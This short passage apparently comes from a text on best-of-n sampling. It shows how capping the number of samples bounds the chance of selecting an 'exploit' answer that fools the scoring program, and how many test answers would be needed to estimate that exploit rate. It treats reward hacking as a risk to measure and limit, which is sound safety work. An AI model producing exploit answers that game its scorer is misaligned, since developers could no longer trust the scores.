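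A fixed limit on n gives best-of-n sampling a similar guarantee. If one in a million ordinary answers is an exploit, a limit of 100 samples keeps the chance of choosing one below one in 10,000. If the rate is one in 1,000, even a single sample is riskier than that. To choose the limit this way, a developer has to know the exploit rate. Being 95 per cent confident that it is below one in a million would take about three million test answers without an exploit, and a way to recognise exploits that the scoring program had missed.
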